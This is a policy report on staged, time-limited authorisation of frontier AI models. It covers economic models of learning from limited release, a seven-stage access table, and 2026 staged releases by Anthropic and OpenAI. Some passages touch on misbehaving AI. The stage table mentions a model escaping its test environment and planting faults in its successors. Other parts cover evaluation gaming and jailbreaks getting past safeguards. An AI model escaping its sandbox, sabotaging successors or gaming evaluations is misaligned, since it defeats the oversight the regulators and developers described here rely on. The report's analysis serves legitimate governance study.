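# Staged authorisation of frontier AI models: how to renew permission as evaluation evidence accumulates

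## What staged authorisation means

Staged authorisation permits the use of an artificial intelligence (AI) model in steps. The authority allows a limited use for a limited time, reviews the evidence from that period, and then widens the permission, renews it unchanged, narrows it or lets it end. The usual alternative is a single decision before release, in which the authority approves or rejects the model after receiving the developer's test results. Approval then stands until somebody makes a case for revoking it.

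In this report, an authorisation is permission to train, use or release a model within a stated scope, on stated conditions and for a stated period before renewal, called its term. A stage is a level of access or scale, such as use inside the company, use by vetted partners or general release. A regulator may renew an authorisation several times at the same stage, or move the model up a stage at every renewal.

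Short terms shift the burden of acting from the authority to the developer. To withdraw a model after a single approval, the authority must gather evidence and justify its decision when customers already depend on the model. With a short term, permission expires on a set date unless the developer returns with evidence to support renewal. Each renewal takes the developer staff and testing time. It also creates uncertainty for customers, such as a hospital that builds its records system on a model and needs to know that the model will remain available.

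### Who gives permission, and for what

Economists call the party that grants permission the principal and the party that acts under it, here the developer, the agent. The principal is usually a regulator, but a government department that buys a model for its own staff can write terms and stages into the contract, and a company's board can impose them on its own managers. Some of the procedures a board would need already exist. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an early comparison of three companies' policies, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. All three policies provided for repeated evaluations and set conditions for halting development or deployment. A board sees more than any outsider, but it is judging its own company. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that companies keep discretion at the key decision points and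 that most have no mechanism for independent oversight of safety decisions.

It is hard to define which models should need authorisation. *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager's summary of a 2023 white paper, defines frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety severely. (A foundation model is one that developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks.) This definition depends on how dangerous a model is, which the principal does not yet know, so lawmakers use proxies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) described a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations in training as the emerging standard. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, adds a test of company size in its 2026 framework. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes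 Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the rules would apply only to developers of very large models that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. In July 2026, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed how to define the models covered among the unknowns of the US government's voluntary review scheme.

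### Why the evidence comes late

Developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do. Anderljung and colleagues point out that researchers have repeatedly found new capabilities in finished models, sometimes after release, by training them a little further, connecting them to tools or wording requests differently.

Public release also tests a model's safeguards more thoroughly, because the public will try far more jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's refusals) than a hired team can in a few weeks. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026) recounts that the US government suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 because another company had found a jailbreak in it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside testers working before release often get limited access to the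 model, limited information about it and little time.

The model itself also changes. Developers and customers train it further and build it into software that lets it search, run code or work through long tasks unattended. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) note in *An FDA for AI?* that such additions can alter a system's risk even when the underlying model stays the same. A clean evaluation result from March may therefore not apply to the system in use in September.

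Staging has an advantage over further laboratory testing when limited use produces evidence that testing cannot, and the principal can still act on that evidence. If longer testing would reveal the same facts, the principal could wait for those results instead.

### The basic ideas, with a school minibus

Suppose a school hires a firm to bring pupils in by minibus. Whether the brakes are sound is a hidden type, a fact about the bus that is fixed before the contract starts and that the school cannot observe. The firm also decides each evening whether to check the bus. This is a hidden action, because the school cannot see what the firm chooses.

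Suppose one such bus in ten has faulty brakes. This 10% is the school's prior, its probability before any evidence. Suppose also that a sound bus always gets through a month without incident and a faulty one does so half the time. Of 100 buses, the 90 sound ones and 5 of the faulty ones will have a quiet month, so a bus that has had a quiet month is faulty with probability 5/95, or about 5.3%. This is the posterior, the probability after the evidence, and it is roughly half the prior. But if faulty brakes caused trouble in only one month out of a hundred, the same quiet month would lower the probability only from 10% to 9.9%.

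The firm's assurance that the brakes are fine is a kind of signal, but the school cannot check it. The contract can make renewal depend on a dated report from an independent garage, which the school can verify.

Commitment is the school's ability to bind itself now to what it will do later. In September it might promise that two clean reports will secure the route until summer. The firm will buy new brake pads on the strength of that promise only if it believes the school will keep it even if a cheaper rival turns up in January. Threats must be believable too, and a threat to withhold the contract if there is no report has little credibility when the pupils have no other way to get to school.

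The school is learning about the firm as well as the bus. A worn cable is a reason to doubt one bus, but a forged logbook is a reason to doubt every bus the firm runs. A regulator likewise learns about both the model and its developer. An evaluation in which a model gives useful help with a biological weapon is evidence about that model, but if the developer held back an incident report for six weeks, the regulator has learned about the developer's diligence and should take that into account when its next model comes up for authorisation. The two kinds of evidence can point in opposite directions, because a careful developer may build a dangerous model and report it at once, while a careless one may happen to build a safe model.

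A firm has more reason to be diligent when it must keep returning to the regulator for permission. Carpenter and Ezell describe this incentive among drug makers, who want a good reputation with the regulator because their profits depend on a stream of new products. Frontier developers release new models within months of each other, so the same incentive should apply to them, though nobody has yet tested this under a standing approval regime.

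### From licensing proposals to time-bound decisions

The word "staged" entered AI policy through a decision by OpenAI. The online post *Staged release* describes how the company published the weights of its language model GPT-2 over nine months in 2019. (Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model.) OpenAI released less powerful versions first and used the intervals to look for problems. It did not need approval from any outside body for any step.

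Proposals for outside permission multiplied in 2023. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked Congress for a regime like that of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States, and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a licensing framework. Anderljung and colleagues thought that regulation might need to include licences but left open whether a licensing regime was yet warranted or feasible. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, described in more detail how a government could issue one licence for the whole process or separate ones for the data centre, the training run and deployment. He wanted licences to depend on evaluations at regular intervals during training, again before deployment, and continuously afterwards. This is close to renewing permission as evidence accumulates, except that Smith's licences had no expiry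 date. Belfield, writing in September 2024, imagined the law tightening in phases, from notice of large training runs to prior approval of them, and eventually to "release gate regulation", in which a regulator authorises deployment based on independent tests. Staged authorisation differs in that its stages apply to a single model rather than to the development of legislation over years.

American lawmakers did not take up these schemes at the time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so Anthropic backed transparency laws instead of pressing for binding rules. He now wanted rules closer to those for aviation, with mandatory third-party testing and a government power to block or reverse a release. Such rules would govern his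 own company, so he has an interest in rules it can meet.

The calls of 2026 came after the US government had begun to intervene in releases case by case, which Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* describes as a de facto licensing scheme. Sexton's August memo for the think tank Third Way comes nearest to staged authorisation. Sexton proposes releasing models in tiers, starting with trusted defenders of critical infrastructure, and making decisions to block or release a model time-limited and as reversible as possible. The memo does not specify how long a term should last or what evidence should be required to renew it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) supplies part of such a standard by giving a system not yet shown to be safe the narrowest access its tier allows, or placing it provisionally in the next tier up until the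 evidence arrives. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed speed limits on AI systems that help to build their successors. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) gives the proposed wait as 60 to 90 days. The same month, a California state report proposed emergency shutdown orders that officials would rescind once the danger had passed, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

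Other proposals stop well short of prior approval. A bipartisan House draft of June 2026 relied on private audits after training and gave no federal agency a veto, as IAPP's *A View from DC* explains. Anthropic's own draft bill is weaker than its chief executive's aviation analogy suggests. Baker Botts reports that, under the bill, the Department of Commerce could stop a model only by asking a federal judge, and only for a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured. The burden would therefore fall on the government rather than on the developer, as it would under prior approval. Some critics reject permission altogether. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Tam's *United States*, a survey of the emerging rules, noted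 in late November 2026 that the federal proposals for mandatory evaluation and suspension had not yet become law.

### The case against approving AI like a medicine

Carpenter and Ezell define "approval regulation" as a regime in which the regulator requires a firm to run tests and then uses the results to decide whether the firm may proceed. A rule that only requires tests or disclosure does not qualify, because it gives the regulator no power to stop the firm based on the results. Staged authorisation is approval regulation in which the regulator can refuse permission again at the end of each term, so their objections to approval regulation apply to it unless repeating the decision makes a difference.

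Staged authorisation suits medicines partly because a drug's molecule stays the same. A frontier model can change, so the regulator must keep deciding which changes make it a new product. An expiry date makes that decision less critical, because the model will be reviewed at renewal however much it has changed. It helps less with a related problem that Carpenter and Ezell raise. A drug regulator can pool data from thousands of patients because they all took the same drug. If a developer updates its model partway through a term, the incident record covers two different systems, and somebody has to judge how much of the evidence from before the update still applies.

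Deep uncertainty about harm is a harder problem. Carpenter and Ezell use the economist Frank Knight's idea of events that we can list but cannot assign probabilities to, and they add that some AI harms may be missing from the list. Financial stress tests before 2008 missed the crisis in this way, because no scenario included a large enough fall in house prices. Staging helps where small harms come before large ones, because a first term with few users can reveal misuse that nobody had thought to test for. It helps very little with harms that are rare and give no warning. For those harms, a term without incidents is weak evidence of safety, because even a dangerous model would probably have had one.

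Risks can also spread beyond the system that the regulator approved. Carpenter and Ezell observe that a failed drug stays on the shelf, whereas a thief can copy a model's weights and another laboratory can build something similar, perhaps in a country with looser rules. When an authorisation lapses, the developer can switch off access through its own servers, but this does not disable the copies. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model* likewise distinguishes hosted models, which the operator can monitor, patch or withdraw, from published weights, which it cannot control in these ways. Staging can at least make publishing the weights the last stage, after the evidence from hosted use is in. It does not prevent theft from the developer, so Carpenter and Ezell ask whether approval should start before a large training run.

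The companies that deploy a model often did not build it, and they may add their own safeguards or leave them out. Many lack the expertise and the access to test the model properly. Limiting an early stage to a dozen named partners makes it easier to track who is deploying the model and with what safeguards, but this becomes difficult again after general release.

Any approval regime also depends on firms doing the follow-up work they promise, and experience in medicine gives some reason to doubt that they will. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that firms had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to further research after five years. A permission that expires gives a firm a stronger reason to finish this work than an open-ended one, provided the regulator is willing to let it expire.

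Carpenter and Ezell stress that their argument is not an "impossibility result". Approval of medicines took most of a century to develop, and they think regulators could learn enough from lighter rules for AI to make approval workable later. They also warn that learning this way is dangerous, because the most severe harms may create conditions that are hard to escape. They are writing about regulation as a whole, but the point also applies to a single model. A regulator that plans to learn from use has to keep the early stages small enough that it can repair the damage from a wrong approval.

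## Decide whether to stage, and how far use may grow before the next review

A regulator that plans to learn from early use of a model must first decide whether what it expects to learn is worth the risk, and then how much use to allow before the next review. Readers can check both decisions with simple arithmetic in the running case, an invented example.

### The running case

A developer wants to release a model for a year. The regulator thinks the model is dangerous with probability 10%. In each quarter, full release brings society a benefit of 10 if the model is safe and a loss of 100 if it is dangerous. The loss is an average, because a dangerous model may do no visible harm for months and then a great deal at once. The regulator therefore cannot tell whether the model is dangerous by watching the losses. A limited release, perhaps to a few vetted partners, has a tenth of the benefit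 and a tenth of the loss. Refusing release brings no benefit and no loss.

An evaluation at the end of the first quarter flags a dangerous model with probability 0.8 and a safe one with probability 0.1.

If the probability of danger is p, a quarter of full release is worth 10(1 − p) − 100p. The break-even probability is 10/110, or about 9.1%. At 10%, each quarter is worth 9 − 10 = −1 and the year is worth −4, so a regulator that must decide once for the whole year refuses release.

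Suppose instead that the regulator allows one limited quarter, followed by full release if the model passes its evaluation. The limited quarter is worth 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. Out of 1,000 such models, 810 of the 900 safe ones pass, and so do 20 of the 100 dangerous ones. A model that passes is therefore dangerous with probability 20/830, or 2.4%, which is well below break-even. A model that fails is dangerous with probability 80/170, or 47%, and the regulator ends its authorisation. Averaged over all 1,000 models, with those that fail counted as zero, each later quarter is worth 0.81 × 10 − 0.02 × 100 = 6.1. The three later quarters are worth 18.3, so the whole plan is worth 18.2.

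The regulator gains 18.2 because it can make the large decision after seeing the evaluation, even though it is no more confident at the start than it was before. Economists call this gain option value, the value of keeping a choice open until better information arrives. Compared with a year of full release, the staged plan gives up 10.8 of the 36 in expected benefit, mostly during the limited quarter, and avoids 33 of the 40 in expected harm.

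These results depend on the size of the harm. If a dangerous model caused harm of 1,000 a quarter, the break-even probability would be about 1%. A model that had passed the evaluation would still be too risky to release, and the regulator would need more evidence than one test can give.

### Early use has to teach something that tests cannot

The developer could also run the evaluation in a closed laboratory during the first quarter, with no outside users. If the result were equally reliable, this plan would be worth 18.3, slightly more than the limited release, because it avoids the expected loss of 0.1 from early use. Early deployment of a model above the break-even probability is therefore worthwhile only if it produces better evidence than closed testing.

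The evaluation would only have to improve slightly. Each extra percentage point of dangerous models it catches is worth 0.3, so raising the detection rate from 80% to 80.3% would make up for the limited quarter.

The small trial's clear advantage here depends on the running case's assumption that a tenth of the use is enough for the whole evaluation. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) instead assumes that the chance of discovering a harm rises in proportion to use, and that safe technologies never cause false alarms. Under these assumptions, a limited release for one quarter in the running case would expose a dangerous model only one time in ten. If no harm was discovered in that quarter, the probability of danger would fall from 10% to 9.1%, which is exactly the break-even point, and the plan would be worth −0.1. A full release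 for one quarter would show for certain whether the model was dangerous. If the regulator could then withdraw a dangerous model, that plan would be worth −1 + 27 = 26.

Gans proves more generally that when regulators can reverse adoption and learning is proportional to use, the best first step is full adoption or none. A limited stage makes sense only if a small amount of use produces more than a proportional share of the learning.

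Whether limited use produces useful evidence about wider use depends on the harm. Fifty security specialists trying to break a model's safeguards may find more weaknesses in a month than a million ordinary users would. A trial with fifty schools would show much less about what happens when every student has the model and teachers change how they set work. Gans uses education to make a similar point about laboratories, which can detect a technology's direct effects but may miss what happens once people adapt to it.

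### When nobody can take the model back

So far we have assumed that the regulator can withdraw the model after a bad result. Suppose instead it can only freeze use at the level already reached, perhaps because hospitals and banks have built systems around the model that they cannot quickly replace. The table compares the value of each plan in the two situations, using the original evaluation.

| Plan for the year | Regulator can withdraw the model | Regulator can only freeze use |
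|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |
| Full release with no review | −4 | −4 |
| Full release for one quarter, then review | 17.3 | −4 |
| Limited release for one quarter, then review | 18.2 | 16.1 |
| Closed testing for one quarter, then review | 18.3 | 18.3 |

If the regulator cannot withdraw the model, a first quarter of full use loses all its value, because the evaluation arrives too late to affect any decision. A limited first quarter keeps most of its value, because only a tenth of full use would be irreversible after a bad result.

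Let x be first-quarter use as a share of full release. With the same numbers and evidence of fixed quality, the plan is worth 18.3 − x if the regulator can withdraw the model and 18.3 − 22.3x if it can only freeze use. Each extra unit of early use therefore lowers the plan's value about 22 times as much when the regulator can only freeze use. In that case, limited use would have to raise the detection rate from 80% to about 88% to be as good as closed testing.

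Even a freeze cannot stop the use of copied weights. If a partner leaked the weights in the first quarter and the model reached full use anyway, the plan would be worth −0.1 − 3 = −3.1. Refusal would have been better, and keeping the first stage small would have gained nothing.

A regulator may also find that evidence comes only in proportion to use, and that it can freeze use but not reverse it. If first-quarter use is a share x of full release, applying Gans's learning rule to the running case gives a plan worth −3 + 29x − 30x². This value peaks at only 4.0, when x is about 48%. A smaller start yields too little evidence, while a larger one leaves too much use in place if the model is dangerous. Gans finds that a regulator who would otherwise refuse may do better by allowing some irreversible use to learn more. One who would otherwise approve should hold some use back.

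### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

In the running case, the regulator chooses the level of use and the developer complies. Real developers usually know more than their regulator, and they often gain more from a success than they lose from harm to other people. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) ask which rule works best when the regulator does not know what the firm will learn or exactly what the firm wants.

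In this model, a technology has a level that can rise or stay the same but never fall. The level could stand for the number of users or the scale of development. The technology is either good, so a higher level benefits society, or bad, so a higher level does more harm. People learn about the technology by raising the level (learning by doing) and by letting time pass at a given level (learning by waiting). The two can interact, since some side effects may appear only after many people have used the technology for a long time.

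Using only its own evidence, the regulator first works out the level of use it would choose if it ran the firm itself, for each date and each possible history of results. That level becomes a cap, and the firm may choose any level up to it without paying a tax or penalty. Good evidence can raise the cap for the next period. Because the level of use never falls, the most the firm can grow before the next review is the gap between its current level and the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this rule an adaptive speed limit.

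Suppose the evaluation in the running case requires limited use and the regulator can only freeze the model afterwards. The cap on use is then a tenth of full release in the first quarter. It rises to full release after a clean evaluation and stays at a tenth after a bad one.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove (Theorem 1) that none of a wide range of taxes, subsidies and quotas gives society a better worst-case result than the speed limit, across everything the firm might learn and a broad class of preferences it might have. No rule can guarantee more than the regulator would achieve by running the firm itself, because the firm may turn out to know nothing extra. They also show that the speed limit never delivers less than this. A firm may stay below the limit because it has private bad news, or because it expects to learn something worth waiting for. In their model the firm is keener on risk than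 society is, so whenever it prefers to hold back, society benefits too.

In the running case, this guarantee is 16.1. A developer might discover before the second quarter that a model is dangerous despite passing the evaluation, and keep it at limited use. If developers always made this discovery, the plan would be worth 21.5.

A rule is time-consistent if the regulator never has reason to replace it later, meaning that no other rule would do at least as well in every case the regulator still considers possible, and better in at least one. In Theorem 2, Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, with a finite number of levels, the speed limit is the only time-consistent rule that also gives the best worst-case guarantee. If a regulator added a bonus for firms that reach the cap, the rule could still give the same guarantee, but the regulator would later prefer to cancel the bonus, because a firm with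 bad news would be more willing to stop early without it. A plain cap gives the regulator no such reason to change course, so it does not depend on promises about later renewals, although other rules may.

In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) find that the best rule is a fixed fee to take part, free experimentation up to a quota, and a ban beyond it. Without a quota, a tax that rises steadily with development can fail badly when harms are rare and extreme. Each period without a disaster can make the firm just optimistic enough to continue, even though the regulator would stop if it held the same belief. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this weak optimism and show that it can make the result for society arbitrarily bad. The quota may still rise, but only when the regulator itself becomes more confident.

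### What the speed limit takes for granted

Theorem 1 requires the firm's payoff to be an increasing, convex function of society's payoff. The firm gains when society gains and loses when society loses, but it gives gains more weight relative to losses than society does. A developer that earns the full benefit of 10 in the running case and bears 50 of the loss of 100 fits this description. It breaks even when the probability of the loss is 16.7%, so it would release a model at 10%.

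Other developers do not fit this case. One that earned only 2 of the 10 but had to pay for all 100 of the harm would break even at about a 2% chance of harm. It would refuse to expand even after a clean evaluation, when society would want it to, and a cap cannot make it expand faster. A developer might also profit from the harm itself. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) gives the example of disinformation that damages democracy but earns money for social media platforms. If such a firm holds back, the regulator can no longer infer that holding back is good for everyone else.

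The model also assumes that the firm cannot influence the regulator's evidence, which depends only on the level of the technology and the time elapsed. If a developer secretly trained dangerous models to pass the evaluation, so that it caught 40% of them instead of 80%, the regulator would still expect the limited-release plan to be worth 18.2, when it would actually be worth 6.2.

The assumption that growth in use is irreversible is too optimistic for published weights. It is too pessimistic for a hosted model, so the regulator can allow such a model more early use.

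The guarantee holds even if the regulator is ignorant about the firm, but it does not protect the regulator from mistakes about the technology. Suppose the regulator in the running case used a starting probability of 10% when the right one was 30%. The plan that seemed to be worth 16.1 with frozen use would lose 8.4. Koh and Sanguanmoo's result supports the form of the rule, but they leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. A regulator still needs good evidence to choose the numbers.

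### How slow should adoption be?

Acemoglu and Lensman recommend much slower growth in use than a quarterly review would suggest. They model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may lead to a disaster. If the disaster happens, some sectors that switched will be unable to go back. As time passes without a disaster, it becomes less likely that one will ever happen, and more sectors should switch.

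In their numerical example, the probability of an eventual disaster starts at 20%, and half of the sectors using the new technology would be unable to switch back. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%. Faster growth calls for slower adoption because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. More of its benefits also lie further in the future, so a short delay gives up relatively little. This result holds when the potential damage is larger than the technology's output, but for smaller damages, faster growth speeds up adoption.

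The timetable is long largely because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns slowly, since a disaster, if there is going to be one, takes 20 years on average to arrive. Under their numbers, it takes about 16 years without a disaster for the probability to fall from 20% to 10%. In the running case, the probability falls from 10% to 2.4% in one quarter because there is an evaluation. A regulator should therefore not treat 40 years as a forecast for AI, but it should expect a similarly slow timetable for any harm that its evaluations cannot detect.

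In their model, the case for waiting depends heavily on irreversibility. If every sector could switch back at once, there would be no reason to wait once the new technology was more productive. Learning in the model also depends only on time, so early adoption teaches nothing. Gans changed this assumption and found that learning from use can justify faster adoption. The two models differ on whether evidence comes from the passage of time or from use, and a regulator can settle that question separately for each harm it is worried about.

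In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, unregulated firms adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Charging the same tax in every sector can slow them down but cannot change the order in which sectors adopt. Regulators can do better by keeping the technology out of the sectors where it could do the most harm until it has a better record.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles instead combine testing with liability for harm. Gans describes their tests as a form of "beta testing" that needs no real adoption, so they resemble the closed quarter in the running case. With testing alone, a developer might still release a model when society would be better off if it didn't. If a result put the probability of danger at 12%, a developer that bore half the losses would still want to release, since its break-even probability is 16.7%. Making it pay for all the harm would lower its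 break-even probability to society's 9.1%. This works only if the developer can afford to pay, so liability is weakest for the largest disasters, where a cap on use matters most. Gan (2026) reports in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that Guerreiro and his colleagues also show that taxes fall short when developers disagree about the risk.

### What a month of waiting buys

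Waiting can also give people time to make a technology safer. Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for this in an extension where a bad technology may become good as safeguards improve. Gan tries to put a value on each month of waiting in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026).

Gan models an AI laboratory during 18 months of rapid progress, beginning with a system that fully automates software engineering and ending with one that outperforms top experts at almost every intellectual task. The danger is a permanent loss of human control. He takes his main numbers from the AI Futures Project, whose worked example gives a 75% probability of catastrophe if development continues at full speed.

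A month's pause allows a month of safety research, which removes a fraction of all the danger still ahead, but it also adds a month of danger from the model already in use. Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly risks, and a 75% probability of catastrophe corresponds to a total of about 1.39. At the start, a month of safety research removes 8.3% of later hazard and the existing model adds very little, so a month's pause lowers the total by about 0.117. This reduction shrinks as development continues. After about month 16, a pause does more harm than good, because the model in use is already very dangerous and little development remains for the research to make safer.

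Gan chose the 8.3% so that a year's pause would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, matching another of the AI Futures Project's judgements, so that fall is not evidence that pauses work. The comparison between protection and exposure does not depend on these figures. If the laboratory would otherwise follow the same path after the pause, and nobody learns anything during it, the pause only adds a period of exposure. A regulator that postpones a decision should therefore be able to name the test or safety work that will take place in the meantime.

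Customers bear much of the cost. Among the policies Gan considers, the cheapest that keeps risk under his monthly ceiling gives up 4.1% of the value of services over five years, but about half of their value over the first two years. If the regulator must allow for the possibility that safety research is only 69% as productive as Gan assumes, the loss rises to 13% over five years and 100% over the first two, because customers get no service until the period of rapid progress ends.

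In his paper on allocating computing power, Gan considers an alternative to delay, which is to move some computing power from customers to safety research while capability research continues on schedule. In the same scenario, this lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51% if customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months.

Both papers concern slowing or redirecting the development of AI. A limited release may delay only the use of AI, not its development, so the losses will differ. In the running case, once a model has passed its evaluation, society loses an expected 7.3 for each further quarter of waiting.

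### When staging costs more than it saves

For a model that is very likely to be safe, staging can be a mistake. If the probability of danger in the running case were 2% and the regulator could freeze use but not withdraw the model, a year of full release would be worth 31.2, compared with 25.9 for starting with a limited quarter. When use can only be frozen, immediate full release is better than a limited start at any probability below about 3.7%. If the regulator can withdraw the model, full release followed by a review is better at any probability below 9.1%, as long as the evidence is equally good. A modest update to a well-understood model may fall in this range, and putting it through every stage would delay benefits for little gain in safety.

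The prospect of regulation can also lead developers to abandon projects before a regulator reviews them. Gans cites Galasso and Luo's study of medical implants, which found that patenting fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability. The cost of staging in the running case does not include projects abandoned for this reason.

Writing in June 2026, Koh and Sanguanmoo said that the 2023 open letter asking laboratories to pause giant AI experiments seemed premature in hindsight. They thought that more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and that building them had taught people a great deal. That experience is a fair example of learning by doing, but it offers little reassurance about rare disasters.

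Another objection is that holding back a domestic developer achieves little if a foreign rival will release a model with the same fault next quarter and customers will switch to it. In that case the regulator's evaluation cannot prevent the harm, much as with leaked weights.

But the rival's model may not have the same fault. In the running case, a model that fails its evaluation has a 47% chance of being dangerous. If a rival's untested model has an independent 10% chance of being dangerous, customers who switch to it are considerably safer than they would have been with the failed model. Competition therefore weakens the case for refusing models in general far more than the case for refusing one that has just failed a good test.

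Firms may also race when both would be better off slowing down. In the two-firm model of *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), firms that are level at the limit of what is safe may race indefinitely or advance only as fast as safety allows, and either outcome can sustain itself. A leader with a close rival may race rather than slow down. Faster progress in safety, higher risk and greater patience all favour restraint. If two firms are level in this way, a regulator with authority over both could use a common speed limit to move them towards the safer outcome, but limiting only one might hand the lead to the other.

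How long a regulator can wait therefore depends on how far behind the rival is. Gan uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that the closest rival country would need about a year to catch up if the leading country stopped advancing altogether. Limiting release for one quarter while development continues would use up only a small part of that lead.

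## Divide access into stages

The running case has two levels of use, limited and full. Real models go through more levels, and some people begin using them well before the public can. The table lists seven stages that a regulator could authorise separately. The first begins at a checkpoint, a copy of the model that the developer saves partway through training.

| Stage | New harm | New evidence | Can the regulator reverse it? |
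|---|---|---|---|
| Training beyond a checkpoint | Thieves can steal a more capable model, and a model that practises with real tools may get out of its test environment | How abilities and misbehaviour grow with training | Mostly. The developer can delete later copies, but not stolen ones |
| Internal use | The model can damage the company's systems, attack others from inside them or put faults into its successors | How the model behaves over weeks of real work | Partly. The company can switch the model off, but the code it wrote stays in use |
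| Outside evaluators | Testers may leak the model, or what they learn about breaking it | Results from people who do not work for the developer | Partly. Testers lose access, but nobody can recall a leak |
| Vetted partners | A partner's employee, or a thief with a partner's password, can misuse the model | What skilled users can do with the model on their own systems | Mostly, while partners are few |
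| General access with safeguards | Anyone who gets past the safeguards can misuse the model, and rivals can train their own models on its answers | Jailbreak attempts by the public, incident reports and false alarms | Partly. The developer can switch off access, but customers may depend on it |
| Fewer safeguards for approved users | Approved users can reach the dangerous functions directly | Whether vetting keeps out the wrong people | Mostly. The developer can close one account at a time |
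| Published weights | Anyone can remove the safeguards | Research by people who could not get access before, but no record of use | No |

A model need not pass through every stage, and many developers will never want to publish their weights.

Training is on the list because a decision at release comes too late to prevent theft. Smith gives the example of a competing country stealing a frontier model trained in a data centre with weak security. To authorise training in stages, the regulator would require the developer to test a checkpoint and continue only if the results were good enough.

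How much a regulator learns from outside evaluators depends on the access the developer gives them. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study that Google supported, describes three levels. With "black-box" access, evaluators can only send requests and read the answers. "Grey-box" access may also let them train the model further or see the probability it gave each possible next word. "White-box" access includes the weights, the training data and the developer's internal documents. Deeper access gives better evidence but makes a leak more damaging, so the level should depend on the question evaluators need to answer. Black-box evaluators can check whether the public could jailbreak a model, but measuring the full extent of its capabilities may require further training.

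The evidence a regulator gathers at one stage may not be enough to decide on the next. A developer picks partners it trusts, so their record shows what skilled users can do with the model but very little about whether strangers could break its safeguards. Ordinary users never reach the functions that the safeguards block, so a year of general access without incidents is not a reason to unlock those functions. That decision depends on how well the developer vets the people who would use them. Before anyone publishes the weights, the regulator needs tests of the model with its safeguards removed, and it needs stronger evidence than at any other stage because it cannot undo the decision.

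### How developers staged their own releases in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both restricted access to their strongest models in 2026, mainly because the models were very good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

On 7 April, Anthropic gave a limited group of organisations that maintain important software access to Claude Mythos Preview, for cybersecurity work only. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) says early access would give defenders time to strengthen their software. The AI vendor WaveSpeedAI names 11 partners and mentions more than 40 others. Anthropic's safety policy did not require the restriction, so the company could have lifted it at any time.

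Anthropic's stated condition for the next stage was having safeguards "strong enough to reliably prevent misuse", after which it hoped to offer models of this strength to all its users. Nine weeks later, it decided that it had them and launched a new model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers, separate AI systems that watch for misuse. When they detect a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, a less capable model answers it. Claude Mythos 5, the same model without the cybersecurity safeguards, went to the existing partners. Anthropic also planned a version for selected biologists, with the biology and chemistry safeguards off but the cybersecurity ones on.

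The main evidence for general release was that outside testers competing for rewards found no universal jailbreak (one method that works on many kinds of request) in more than 1,000 hours of testing. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test, and Anthropic released the model anyway. Its announcement gives no pass mark, so an outsider cannot tell how much more progress would have delayed the release. The US government suspended Fable 5 over a jailbreak later that month.

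Anthropic also began keeping customers' traffic on these models for 30 days, partly to spot new jailbreaks. A regulator could require the same at the general-access stage, which will produce little evidence if nobody keeps records.

By November, Anthropic had a newer pair of models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and had opened verification programmes through which security teams and life scientists could apply for access. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes who can apply but mentions no test result that would open the programmes to more people.

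OpenAI divided the functions of GPT-6 Astra in a similar way in September. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the general version will review code for security flaws and fix them, but will refuse to write programs that exploit them. A small group of "alpha testers" got the more advanced functions, which OpenAI planned to extend to other defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme.

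According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in OpenAI's jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI offered this as part of its evidence that Astra was safe enough for general release. It named no result from the alpha testers that would justify giving more defenders the advanced functions. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to widen access. Fortune (2026) reports that the company considers defensive cybersecurity sales a critical source of revenue.

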